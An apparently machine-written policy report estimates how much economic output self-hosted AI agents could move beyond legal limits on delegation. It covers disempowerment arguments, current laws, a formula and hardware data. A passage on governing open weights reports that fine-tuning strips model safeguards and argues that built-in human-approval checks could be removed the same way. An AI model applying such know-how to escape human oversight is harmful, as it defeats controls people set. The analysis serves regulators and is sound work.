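# Estimating how much economic output self-hosted AI agents could move beyond limits on delegation

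## Self-hosted agents and limits on delegation

A self-hosted AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step work using a model run on hardware its operator owns or controls. A delegation limit is a binding rule that limits or sets conditions on the work or decisions people may hand to AI without human approval. If a country adopted such a rule, a firm or person could exceed it with a self-hosted agent, and no AI company or cloud provider would see the work. No government appears to have set a general limit of this kind, so any estimate of how much of an economy's output could move to self-hosted agents, and in which sectors, depends on assumptions about what the rule would be. No published estimate of that share seems to exist.

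### What an agent is and where it runs

The model is the part of an agent that does the reasoning. It consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that the developer sets through training. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on servers it controls and sells access over the internet. The developer of an open-weight model publishes them, so anyone with suitable hardware can download and run them. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, defines "open-weight" by what third parties can do with the weights (download, run and adapt them) and distinguishes it from both fully open-source software and remote access. A user with a copy of the weights doesn't depend on a provider every time the model runs, as a user renting remote access does.

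A model by itself answers prompts. It becomes an agent when the software around it breaks a goal into steps, keeps a memory between steps and connects it to tools such as a browser or a company database. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes agents as systems that can independently take actions to pursue complex goals with only limited human oversight. Its opening example is an office vending machine that Anthropic had its model Claude run in 2025. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and lost money, partly by selling metal cubes below cost. A repeat months later, with better models and a second agent acting as chief executive, did much better in Anthropic's offices but badly at a newspaper. Systems can be agents to different degrees, and *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) uses a scale with five dimensions, including how complex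 the system's goals are and how autonomously it operates. Anyone drafting a delegation limit would have to draw a line somewhere on that scale.

Where the model runs determines who else can see or stop an agent's work. An agent built on a closed model sends a request over the internet to the model's provider for each reasoning step. The provider ordinarily logs these requests and can refuse to serve the customer. The provider may not see everything, however. Some providers let business customers turn off the logging of inputs and outputs, as Bollinger and colleagues note, and an agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code sends its reasoning to the provider while its tools act on the customer's own computer. Still, an authority that wants to stop the work can send the provider an order.

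A customer who runs an open-weight model on a rented cloud machine chooses the model and can alter it, but someone else owns the computer. The cloud provider has the customer's account and billing records and can shut the machine down, though it may know little about what the model is doing. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) reviews proposals to make cloud companies gatekeepers that check customers' identities and keep records, much as banks do. Ansari adds that these checks suit a few large customers running long training jobs better than large numbers of small automated requests.

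When an agent runs on the operator's own machine, neither of those companies is involved. Bollinger and colleagues find that this setup has no billing relationship and no third party that can see what the agent is doing. The computer still holds traces, but reading them takes privileged access, which in practice only the operator or an inspector with a legal right to enter would have. However, an agent that sells goods on a marketplace or takes card payments deals with other parties, who see the result even if they never see the agent. Some of those dealings pass through a licensed interface, a point where the law lets only an authorised person or firm act. The operator also has to use a weaker model, because the models anyone can download trail the best closed ones by some interval, called the capability lag.

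The models and software needed for self-hosting are widely available. Gomes counts more than two million public models on the hosting site Hugging Face by 2025, and points to two free programs, Ollama and LM Studio, that run compressed versions on consumer hardware. Many operators self-host for ordinary reasons, such as keeping client data away from a foreign provider, so having a private model is very weak evidence that its owner means to break a rule.

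### Why anyone would limit delegation

Many AI rules target systems that malfunction or discriminate. A limit on delegation itself needs a different argument, which *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) provides. The paper observes that economies, states and cultures serve human interests tolerably well, partly because people deliberately control them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. It argues that the larger reason is that these institutions have never been able to run without people. Pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of US GDP for more than a century, and consumer spending is around 70%, so firms need people both as workers and as customers. A government that relies on taxes from its citizens' work has a reason to educate them and listen to them, and its soldiers and police officers can refuse orders.

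Suppose AI then does most of this work better and more cheaply. Firms that insist on close human oversight fall behind competitors that don't. A state that draws its revenue from AI profits has less need of its citizens, and Kulveit and colleagues compare it to states that live on oil income and can neglect their citizens. Fixing one problem can also worsen another. For instance, supporting people who have lost their wages gives the state more power over them at a time when they have less influence over it. The end result is an effectively irreversible loss of human influence, which can happen without any AI system disobeying its user. On this account, better-behaved AI wouldn't be enough, because the harm comes from how much people delegate.

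Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the argument includes only the feedback that makes matters worse. Societies facing a disruptive technology also organise and fight over it, and sometimes reverse course, whereas the people in this scenario move towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. The objection has force against the scenario as a forecast, but less as a case against limits, since a delegation limit would be the kind of corrective that Jedlička expects people to demand.

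*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets a stricter test for the catastrophe, under which people are permanently disempowered only if they lose meaningful influence and will never have a realistic way to regain it. Dependence and temporary delegation don't meet that test. If that is right, the percentage of work done by AI is at best a rough proxy, and whether enough people could still take the work back would matter more. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models in practice, argues that people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous agents. Such a team could outperform people working alone while its output drifts away from human values, and a limit that counted only unsupervised AI work would miss this.

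Kulveit and colleagues include limits on delegation among their remedies, such as mandatory human oversight of critical decisions and restrictions on AI autonomy in particular domains. They expect these limits to serve "mostly as stopgaps", because limits sacrifice value, and the more value they sacrifice, the stronger the incentive to get around them. Limits also work poorly if only some countries adopt them. Self-hosted agents matter here because they give people a way around the limits without leaving the country.

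### Four forms a limit could take

In the mildest form, lawmakers list certain decisions, such as dismissing an employee or refusing a loan, and require a person to approve each one. An agent may still do all the preparation, so most work carries on as before. These decisions usually affect a particular person, so someone outside the firm's management often has a reason to complain if the firm breaks the rule.

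A cap on the share of work delegated follows most directly from the disempowerment argument and would be by far the hardest to administer. Officials would have to decide what to count, such as hours, decisions or spending, and then measure AI's share of it. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of GDP separately from labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions made primarily by AI, and the scale of unsupervised AI spending. They propose these as measures of how far disempowerment has progressed, and using any of them as a legal cap would require company-level figures that firms could dispute line by line.

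Registration requires an operator to tell the authority which agents it runs and for what purpose, but does not limit how much it delegates to them. The EU already has a related requirement. According to the Council of the EU's *Timeline* of its AI legislation, the May 2026 deal on simplifying the rules reinstated a duty on providers to register certain systems even where they consider them exempt from the high-risk class. A register covers only operators who are willing to register. However, a registration requirement can make unregistered operation an offence in itself, which helps once an inspector has found a case by other means.

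The last form limits how long an agent can run unsupervised. The agent must stop and report to a person after a set number of hours, much as transport law limits how long a lorry driver can drive. This rule is easy to state and targets the long unattended runs that replace whole jobs. But it depends on a log, and for a self-hosted agent that log is on the operator's own computer.

The answer to any question about evasion depends on the form of the limit. The employee who lost the job may reveal a breach of an approval rule, and a company's accounts may show a breach of a cap. Outsiders are unlikely to notice that an agent ran for thirty hours instead of eight. An estimate for delegation limits in general would mix these cases together.

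### What the law requires as of December 2026

The EU's AI Act, the nearest thing to a comprehensive AI law, doesn't cap delegation. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but aren't automatically high-risk. Most of the Act's substantive duties apply only to high-risk systems, which are safety-related systems in regulated products and systems meant for one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice. According to the Council of the EU, these duties will apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products.

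In May 2026, three Chinese government bodies jointly issued a document specifically on AI agents. City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations* reports that the document requires human oversight, leaves the final decision with the user, and subjects high-risk sectors such as healthcare to government filing and product recalls. It also sets a goal of 70% adoption across major industries by 2027, which encourages delegation. The official notice from China's State Council calls the document implementation guidelines, while Nair, in *China activates world's first national AI agent governance framework*, calls it legally binding. The official description is the safer one to rely on. Nair also reports that the Congressional Research Service knew of no US federal guidance specifically on agentic AI as of 6 July 2026.

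Some narrower rules require a human in particular decisions, the clearest of which is California's. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, on 30 September 2026 (California Employment Law Report), and it applies from 1 July 2027. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) explain in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* that the act bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If an employer relies primarily on such a system, a human must corroborate its output and the employee must receive a notice afterwards. Tobey, Carr and Atleson knew of no other US state that bans sole reliance.

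Colorado addresses the same problem in hiring by putting the burden of proof on employers. Its law on automated decisions takes effect on 1 January 2027. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) quotes the hiring rule, under which the state presumes that an AI score or ranking materially influenced the outcome if it reached the employer before or during the decision. To rebut this, the employer needs evidence of what the human reviewer actually did. From the same day, California will enforce separate privacy regulations on significant automated decisions. These require advance notice, an opt-out or an appeal to a human, and an explanation of the outcome, according to Min's *The ADM moment*.

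SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026) questions how much such rules constrain anyone, citing a 2018 letter in which a lawyer for Amazon described a system that generated warnings and terminations "without input from supervisors". Amazon replied that supervisors could override it. California's requirement may change little if the reviewer only checks the machine's output against the machine's own numbers. An employer who can satisfy a rule with a quick signature also has hardly any reason to move work beyond it, so a weakly enforced approval rule might achieve very little and produce very little hidden activity.

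These laws are only partial precedents, because they cover decisions about individuals and do not limit how much work a firm may delegate. However, a general limit could copy the way they attach the duty to the decision. An employer who dismisses someone based on a self-hosted model's output has the same duty as one who used a cloud service.

### Whether anyone can govern open weights

The pessimistic view starts from the fact that weights are files, so once a developer has published them, nobody can recall every copy, and a ban in one country doesn't apply to copies in another. Gomes thinks restrictions by any single jurisdiction are unlikely to contain the spread of weights, and cites the Chinese company DeepSeek, which released a highly capable open-weight model in January 2025 despite US export restrictions on chips.

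Owners can retrain a model they have downloaded, so building the limit into the model doesn't solve the problem. Gomes reports that the UK AI Security Institute found that a few dozen training examples can remove a model's safeguards within minutes. Bollinger and colleagues cite a survey of 8,608 online repositories of models with modified safeguards, which had been downloaded 43.1 million times. The modified versions complied with 80% of unsafe requests, compared with 19.2% for the originals. Those safeguards concern harmful requests, and nobody has run the same test on a built-in instruction to stop and wait for human approval. But such an instruction would be stored in the same weights, and there's no evident reason it would be harder to remove.

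Ansari reports that fifteen of twenty mechanisms for monitoring or controlling models while they run already have commercial technology behind them. However, the ratings come from large commercial providers and hold only if whoever deploys the model cooperates. Ansari treats local use of open-weight models as a gap in coverage, so we can infer almost nothing about self-hosted agents from this count.

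Restricting access may also move use from places that someone can partly audit to places where hardly anyone can. Gomes argues that this happens when authorities offer no supervised alternative. In a 2025 Gartner survey that Gomes cites, 69% of 302 cybersecurity leaders had evidence or suspicions that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. That figure counts organisations with any suspected use. It doesn't measure how much work was involved, and the tools were online services.

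Those who think regulators can keep some control focus on what agents need besides the model file, starting with hardware. Gomes, who accepts most of the pessimistic case, proposes chips that can attest to what they are running, and notes that the United States has roughly three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance (GPUs are the processors that run most AI). The record of chip controls so far supports both sides. US prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips, which shows that smugglers can get around the controls and that investigators catch some of them. Attestation would do nothing about the machines people already own, and it looks more useful against large installations than against a single workstation.

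Financial checks and legal liability can reach self-hosted agents that other limits miss. Ansari finds that retraining a model removes the controls inside it, while controls on outside platforms can persist. An agent's earnings have to arrive somewhere, and a bank can check its customers without knowing what software they run. According to Gomes, the EU's revised product liability rules treat modified models as products and hold the firms that deploy them liable, which exposes commercial operators to losses but hardly affects non-commercial misuse. Large organisations are the most exposed because they have assets a court can seize and staff who might report a breach, and laws such as California's already cover them explicitly as employers.

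The two camps disagree less than they seem to, because one is talking about the model and the other about what its operator does with the output. The pessimists look right about the model, and it is prudent to assume that a determined operator can get a capable one and run it unobserved. But the operator still has to sell something, and in most lines of business sales are much harder to hide than software.

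## Defining the share to be estimated

An estimate of evasion has to distinguish the potential share from the expected share. The potential share is the part of an economy's value added that self-hosted agents could produce beyond a delegation limit without passing an outside check. Value added is a sector's output minus the goods and services it buys in. The expected share is the part of the potential share that operators would actually move. It is smaller because some people follow a rule even when they could break it unseen.

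### The formula

For each sector the estimator needs four numbers:

- **v**, the sector's share of the economy's value added
- **f**, the fraction of that value added that a self-hosted agent could produce and that the limit forbids the operator to delegate
- **u**, the fraction of that work that reaches its user without an outside check, such as a bank's review or an auditor's signature
- **n**, the fraction of the unchecked work that operators would move beyond the limit

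The potential share is the sum of v × f × u over all sectors, and the expected share is the sum of v × f × u × n. For example, a sector with 10% of value added, where f is 0.5, u is 0.4 and n is 0.3, adds 10% × 0.5 × 0.4, or 2% of the economy's value added, to the potential share. It adds 2% × 0.3, or 0.6%, to the expected share.

Counting tasks can easily make f too high. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) compares production to a chain in which making 17 of 20 links infinitely strong may achieve little, because the other three still limit the chain's strength. An agent that can do 17 of a firm's 20 tasks doesn't produce 85% of its value added if the other three are scarce and expensive. Each task should therefore count in proportion to what it earns. Value added also includes the return on buildings, machines and land, which an agent doesn't replace. If pay makes up 60% of a sector's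 value added and an agent could do half of the paid work, f is about 0.3.

The formula measures only the value of the work that moves, and the amount of output that depends on that work could be many times larger. For example, a firm might have an agent do 2% of its work by value and be unable to deliver anything if that agent stopped.

### Why averages mislead

Suppose the sector in the example has two equal halves. One half sells written reports directly to clients, and its u is 0.8 and its n is 0.5. In the other half, all work passes through a licensed interface, so u is 0, and n is 0.1. The sector averages are still 0.4 for u and 0.3 for n, and their product is 0.12. But the true figure is 0.20, the average of the products for each half (0.40 and 0). The sector's expected share is therefore 1.0% of the economy's value added instead of 0.6%.

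The missing 0.08 is the covariance of u and n, which measures how much they tend to be high in the same places. We should expect it to be positive in practice, since operators have more reason to try to break the limit where nobody checks. One remedy is to measure n only over the work that escapes checks, as the definition above requires. In this sector, n is then 0.5, and the estimate is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20. A survey that asked every firm in the sector whether it would break the limit would give an n of 0.3, making the estimate too low.

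Averaging f and u can produce the opposite error. Suppose f is 0.8 and u is 0.1 in half of a sector, as might be true of payments work that software does well and banks check closely. In the other half, f is 0.2 and u is 0.7. Multiplying the averages gives 0.20, but the true figure is 0.11.

Data on real agents vary in a similar way. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined about a million tool calls, which are single actions such as running code or sending a message. A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them. The figure was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for highly complex ones, so the average understates how much of the harder work went ahead without a person. The estimator should split a sector until f, u and n are roughly uniform within each part, or at least separate the parts where u is near zero.

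### Which total to divide by

Value added is the best denominator for the headline figure, mainly because it counts nothing twice. BEA, the US agency that compiles the national accounts, illustrates this with a kayak manufacturer that buys fibreglass, rubber and aluminium. Suppose the firm sells kayaks for $1 million and spends $600,000 on materials and energy. Its value added is the remaining $400,000, which goes to pay, taxes and profit. The $600,000 is counted as the value added of its suppliers and of the firms that supply them. In BEA's accounts, value added summed over all industries equals GDP.

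However, the US Census Bureau and BEA define value added differently. BEA notes that the Census Bureau's measure includes the services an industry purchases. An estimator who took manufacturing figures from the Census Bureau and legal or accounting figures from BEA would count some office work twice, and this is the kind of work an agent is most likely to do.

Revenue is easier to find, since companies publish it, but adding up revenues counts the kayak maker's materials twice, once in the supplier's sales and again in the price of the kayak. Payroll avoids this double counting but has a worse problem. When an agent replaces an employee, the wage disappears from the total, so a sector could move most of its work beyond the limit and appear to have shrunk. Payroll works only if the estimator uses figures from before the change, and even then it leaves out owners who live on profits.

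Hours are an attractive unit because much of the research on AI and jobs is about tasks and working time. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) counts a task as exposed if access to a current AI system could at least halve the time it takes at equal quality. It then weights tasks by how long workers spend on them, so that an occasional task doesn't count as much as a constant one. According to the paper, the result is not the share of an occupation that will be automated. To get from such an index to f, the estimator has to convert hours into value, because an hour of a surgeon's time is worth more than an hour of a clerk's, and then discount tasks that AI speeds up but can't finish alone. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) does something close to the conversion into value by weighting task exposure by GDP, which makes it the nearest precedent for v × f.

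The number of decisions is the measure closest to the concern behind delegation limits, but decisions have no standard size. The European Commission keeps a public database in which online platforms must explain each decision to remove or restrict content. It lists 3.71 billion decisions over 180 days, about eight for every EU resident, and platforms classed 42% of them as fully automated. These decisions all come from one narrow activity within a few hundred companies, yet in an economy-wide count they would far outnumber Europe's hiring, lending and investment decisions.

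Companies also don't agree on what counts as automated, even when the law gives them a form to fill in. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared the database with the platforms' own transparency reports for the second half of 2025. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automated moderation in their reports but marked none of their database entries as fully automated. X marked nearly all of its entries as involving no automation, although it had acted on the content almost instantly. The totals differed too. For one class of decisions, YouTube had about 170,000 in the database and 30 million in its report. A legal cap on the share of decisions made by AI would face the same problem, and firms would have much more reason to choose a convenient definition.

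Kulveit and colleagues propose counting only major corporate decisions. This seems the right supplement to value added, if someone can settle which decisions are major.

### Falling prices

The choice of denominator matters most when AI makes an activity cheap. Suppose an activity accounts for 10% of output and 10% of decisions. Agents then cut the price of each decision to a twentieth of its previous level, and customers buy five times as many. If the rest of the economy stays the same, spending on the activity falls by 75% and its share of output falls from 10% to 2.7%, while its share of decisions rises from 10% to 36%.

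*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) traces this pattern to William Baumol, who observed in 1967 that sectors with fast productivity growth, such as agriculture, often see their share of GDP decline. More recently, according to Jones, information technology's share of US value added has stayed between roughly 3% and 4.5% since the 1980s, even though computers are now everywhere.

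In Jones and Tonetti's model in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), an automated task's share of output is proportional to its quantity relative to total output, raised to the power (σ − 1)/σ. Here σ measures how easily one task can substitute for another. They assume it is below 1, so the power is negative and a more abundant task has a smaller share. If σ were 0.5, the power would be −1, and a tenfold rise in the task's relative quantity would cut its share to a tenth of its previous level.

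In *Measuring the AI Economy*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) estimate that the price of AI output of a given quality falls by about 94% a year. They put the part of US GDP that comes from AI computation at about $250 billion in 2025, less than 1% of the total. It grew by about 145% in a year in money terms, and by about 2,600% after adjusting for quality. The adjustment relies on benchmark scores, whose link to economic value they acknowledge is uncertain. The estimate also starts from the electricity that data centres use, so it would leave out an agent running on an office workstation.

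The output share doesn't have to shrink, though. In the model in *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), AI keeps taking over new tasks, and the growing number of tasks outweighs the falling price of each. Korinek and McKelvey expect prices to fall more slowly, or even rise, once buyers compare AI with human wages instead of last year's AI. The evidence on demand is also mixed. *State of AI* (2026), a study of usage on the model marketplace OpenRouter, found that demand responds only weakly to price overall, so price cuts reduce total spending. But use of some very cheap models grew so much that total consumption rose.

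An estimator can avoid most of this by fixing v in a base year before the limit takes effect. The activity in the example then stays at 10%. The result measures how much of the economy's existing work has moved and excludes work that people order only because agents have made it cheap.

### What to leave out

The estimate should compare an economy under the limit with the same economy, using the same AI models, without it. Suppose a firm would delegate 60% of its work to agents if there were no limit, but the law caps delegation at 40%. The firm reports 40%, runs another 10% on its own machine without reporting it, and gives the remaining 10% to its staff. Only the unreported 10% belongs in the estimate. Counting all the agents' work would give 50%, most of which the limit permits, and counting everything the cap blocks would give 20%. In the formula, f is 0.2 and n is 0.5, if no outsider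 checks the work.

The share should also exclude output that would be hidden anyway. A plumber who hides cash income from the tax office may start using an agent to write quotes, but the limit on delegation didn't cause the hiding. The share should include the output of a business that used to declare its income but stopped to keep an inspector from noticing its agents.

Work hosted by a provider that the authority can regulate needs its own estimate, even when the customer is breaking the limit. If the provider refuses service and the customer moves the work to a private machine, the work then counts toward the share, and n should allow for such customers. Work hosted by a foreign provider that ignores the authority's orders fits neither group and is best reported on a separate line.

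### How the form of limit changes f and n

Under an approval rule, f is small, and its size depends on which decisions lawmakers list. A rule requiring approval only for actions that appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, would have covered 0.8% of the actions in Anthropic's sample. A rule requiring some human involvement in every action would have affected about 27%. These figures can't be used directly as f because they are shares of actions at one company and over-represent software work, which takes many small steps. Where a quick signature satisfies the rule, n should also be low.

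Tightening a cap on the share of work delegated raises both f and n, because more work lies beyond the cap and the incentive to evade it is stronger. Suppose agents could do 60% of a sector's work. With a cap of 50%, f is 0.1, and with a cap of 20%, it is 0.4. If n equaled f in both cases, f × n would rise from 0.01 to 0.16, so four times as much blocked work would lead to sixteen times as much evasion. Setting n equal to f is only an illustration, but any estimate that holds n fixed while tightening the cap is probably too low.

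If registration is compulsory, everything an unregistered agent does is beyond the limit, so f includes all the work an agent can do. The value of n depends on how burdensome registration is for the operator. It could be close to zero if registering means filling in a form, and much higher if registered firms can expect inspections or a tax on their agents.

Limits on unsupervised running time affect only work that needs long runs. In Anthropic's data on its coding agent, the median stretch of work lasted about 45 seconds, and by January 2026 only one in a thousand lasted more than about 45 minutes. A four-hour limit would have affected almost nobody then, but f under such a rule grows as agents work for longer. The limit could raise or lower n, because outsiders would rarely notice a breach, but stopping every four hours for a brief check takes so little effort that many operators would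 have no reason to evade the rule.

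## Testing what work a privately run agent can do

The fraction f depends on how much paid work a self-hosted agent can finish, which depends first on the operator's hardware. An estimator can find the largest model that fits in the machine's memory, check that the machine runs it fast enough, and look up how much work models of that quality complete.

### Memory

A machine can run a model at a useful speed only if the model's parameters fit in the machine's fast memory. Their size in bytes is the number of parameters times the bits per parameter, divided by eight. Developers commonly publish models at 16 bits per parameter, and users then compress them to about 4 bits by rounding the values. At 4 bits, a model with 27 billion parameters needs 13.5 GB. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters and needs 1,400 GB. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*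 (scaling01, 2026) describes Kimi K3 as by far the largest open-weight model at its release in July 2026.

Actual files differ a little from the formula because compression tools keep the most sensitive parts of a model at higher precision. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) lists Qwen3.6 27B, a 27-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, at 15 GB and DeepSeek V4 Flash, which has 284 billion parameters, at 80.8 GB. The DeepSeek file uses only about 2.3 bits per parameter, which is possible because most of the model still works after very coarse rounding. Compression reduces accuracy somewhat. At 4 bits, a model like Qwen3.6 27B typically loses one to three points on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of several tests on which the uncompressed version scored 46.

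An agent also needs working memory for its instructions, the files it is reading and the record of its earlier steps. The amount grows with the length of this text, measured in tokens (short words or pieces of longer ones). On a laptop with 128 GB of memory, the larger models barely fit beyond about 64,000 tokens. The table below assumes, as a rule of thumb, that a quarter of the memory is left free.

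| Hardware | Memory | Largest model at 4 bits | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One consumer graphics card, or a laptop with similar memory | 24–32 GB | 36–48 billion parameters | up to about $2,500 |
| High-memory laptop or workstation | 128 GB | about 190 billion | several thousand dollars |
| Server with eight AI chips | 640 GB–2.3 TB | 1–3.5 trillion | $160,000 or more for the chips |
| Cluster of four such servers | 2.6–9.2 TB | 4–14 trillion | $640,000 or more for the chips |

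The costs are rough. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, put Nvidia's top gaming card, the RTX 5090, at under $2,500 in August 2025, so a new estimate would need the current price. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts server chips at tens of thousands of dollars each as of November 2026. The table assumes $20,000, the lowest figure that fits this description, and leaves out the rest of the machine, the power supply and the cooling. The memory range for servers runs from Nvidia's older H100 chips, with 80 GB each, to its B300 chips, with 288 GB.

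Kimi K3 therefore needs a recent eight-chip server or several older ones, while Qwen3.6 27B fits on a graphics card that many people own for gaming. In *Agents for document redaction and review tasks (open vs closed-source)*, Pedrick-Case ran Qwen3.6 27B as an agent on a 24 GB card to test whether it could redact documents without the files leaving the machine.

### Speed

A machine that produces 50 tokens a second produces 4.3 million a day if it never stops. Fifty tokens a second is a realistic speed for some models on a good laptop. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* reports 40 to 60 tokens a second for gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI.

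The main constraint is how fast the machine can read its memory, because it has to read every parameter it uses for each token it writes. An older model with 70 billion parameters reads about 40 GB per token at 4 bits, so the same laptop wrote only 8 to 12 tokens a second with it. gpt-oss-120B is larger but much faster, since it uses only 5.1 billion of its 117 billion parameters for any one token. Qwen3.6 27B uses all of its parameters for every token, which means reading 15 GB each time. The newest of these laptops reads 614 GB a second, so it can write at most about 41 tokens a second with that model. Speeds fall by 30% to 50% once the text passes about 10,000 tokens. Agents usually work with long texts, so 2 to 3 million tokens a day is a safer planning figure than 4.3 million.

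Some long tasks use more than that. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a study by Lyptus Research that measured models' time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex had a time horizon of 3.1 hours with a budget of 2 million tokens per task, and 10.5 hours with 10 million. At 50 tokens a second, a laptop would take 11 hours to produce 2 million tokens and 2.3 days to produce 10 million. A skilled person would finish the 10.5-hour task in less than a day and a half of normal working hours. The laptop times may be somewhat too long, since a token budget may include text the model only reads, and machines read much faster than they write.

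Shorter tasks are easily within reach of a laptop. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 45 minutes and $26.54 per task on the Artificial Analysis index (O'Shei, 2026, *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*). At $40 per million output tokens, that would buy at most about 660,000 output tokens, which a laptop could generate in under four hours. But the whole test run came to 275 million tokens, which would take the laptop 64 days.

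Speed therefore limits the amount of work more than the kind. If a firm has ten suitable tasks a day and its machine can finish four, f is 40% of what it would be if only the model's ability mattered, until the firm buys more machines. A server is much less constrained because it can handle many requests in one pass through its memory.

### How far self-hosted models trail closed ones

Most tests of AI at work use closed models. To apply their results to self-hosted agents, the estimator has to allow for the capability lag.

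The broadest measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts many benchmarks on one scale. As scaling01 explains, a statistical model uses all the scores together to estimate how difficult each benchmark is and how capable each AI model is. Models can therefore be compared without all taking the same tests, and success on a hard test counts for more. Edwards and Emberson (2026) applied the index to models released since January 2026 in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*. The best open-weight models trailed the best closed models by four months on average, up from three in an earlier analysis from October 2025. The average gap in score was 8 points, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Individual releases vary around that average. In Epoch AI's data, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, below the 153.5 that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored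 five months earlier.

The lag is longer in some skills. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that it was six to seven months in cybersecurity in October 2026. In an analysis they cite, GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160 on a cybersecurity version of the index, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The best closed models scored 171 at the time. Some of these scores are based on only a few tests. The lag was also about seven months on a September 2026 test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly, listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

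Government testers have reached similar results. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well on narrow cyber tasks as a closed model from February 2026. On longer exercises, it only matched a closed model from November 2025. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable in cybersecurity than the strongest closed US models. The gap between AISI's two results matters for f because a delegation limit mainly concerns long, unsupervised work.

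The estimated lag depends heavily on the benchmark. scaling01 calculates that Kimi K3 trailed by only 1.2 to 1.6 months on the Artificial Analysis index, but by 4.4 to 5.3 months on a preliminary score for Epoch's index. The Artificial Analysis index is arguably the better guide to f, because more than half of its weight goes to agent tasks and short coding problems, and scaling01 regards it as a good measure of everyday usefulness. But open-weight models struggled even with well-defined tasks in Epoch's October 2026 test of office work, so an estimate that used a lag of six weeks would probably be too high, and four to seven months seems safer.

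### The best open model and the best one a firm can run

These lags describe open-weight models of any size. An ordinary firm with one graphics card can't run Kimi K3. The firm could rent a cloud machine that can, but then the agent would no longer be self-hosted.

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open models small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card lag the best closed models by 6 to 12 months. It compared the two groups' scores on several tests, and warned that the real lag might be longer because developers of small models are more likely to tune them to particular benchmarks.

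Epoch AI's later data allow a rough update. In February 2026, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, the hosted version of a 35-billion-parameter model, scored 144.9 on the capabilities index. A model of that size needs 17.5 GB at 4 bits per parameter, so it fits on a 24 GB graphics card. OpenAI's o3 had scored 147.3 ten months earlier, in April 2025. The Qwen score's margin of error runs from 141 to 151, so the true lag could be several months shorter or longer, but ten months is within the earlier range.

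Moving up from a graphics card to a 128 GB laptop gained little in the spring of 2026. The best model that fitted on the laptop, DeepSeek V4 Flash, scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, one point above Qwen3.6 27B, which is less than a fifth of its size. Moving to a server gains much more. Operators therefore fall roughly into two groups. Those with one or a few ordinary machines have a lag of about ten months, and those with a server or cluster have a lag of four to seven months. The number of operators who could be in the second group also depends on the world's stock of AI chips.

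Both groups keep improving without buying anything. The best score available on a 128 GB laptop rose from 10 to 47 between May 2024 and May 2026. Any value of f therefore needs a date, and a value from last year is probably too low.

### Chat answers and finished work

The most optimistic evidence about small models comes from *Intelligence per Watt*, a November 2025 paper by Jon Saad-Falcon, Avanika Narayan and colleagues at Stanford University and Together AI. They compared more than 20 local models with frontier cloud models on over a million real chat and reasoning queries. According to a summary by the investor Tunguz, the best single local model matched or beat a frontier model on 71.3% of queries in 2025, up from 48.7% in 2024 and 23.2% in 2023. Sending each query to the local model that handled it best raised the figure to 89%. Part of that gain comes from choosing among over 20 local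 models but only three cloud models.

The paper's main measure, accuracy per unit of power, rose 5.3 times over the two years. Better models contributed a factor of 3.1 and better chips a factor of 1.7. Cloud chips were still at least 1.4 times as efficient as local ones when running the same models. Self-hosting therefore uses modestly more electricity, which is unlikely to deter anyone from doing it.

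The figures count queries, so they don't support Tunguz's conclusion that local models are sufficient for the great majority of knowledge work. Answering a single query is a small part of most jobs. Tunguz also excludes a large part of the work, agreeing that long multi-step reasoning and the hardest technical subjects still need the cloud. Errors also accumulate when an agent works alone. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time and never notices a mistake completes a 50-step task correctly only 36% of the time.

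Epoch AI tested finished work directly in October 2026 by giving six AI models 11 of its own staff's tasks. The tasks covered five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and experiment planning. Each model had roughly the information a new employee would get, its own workspace and Google account, and one attempt without help. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria Epoch would apply to an employee, according to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026). Yet the work on every task would have needed revision or been rejected.

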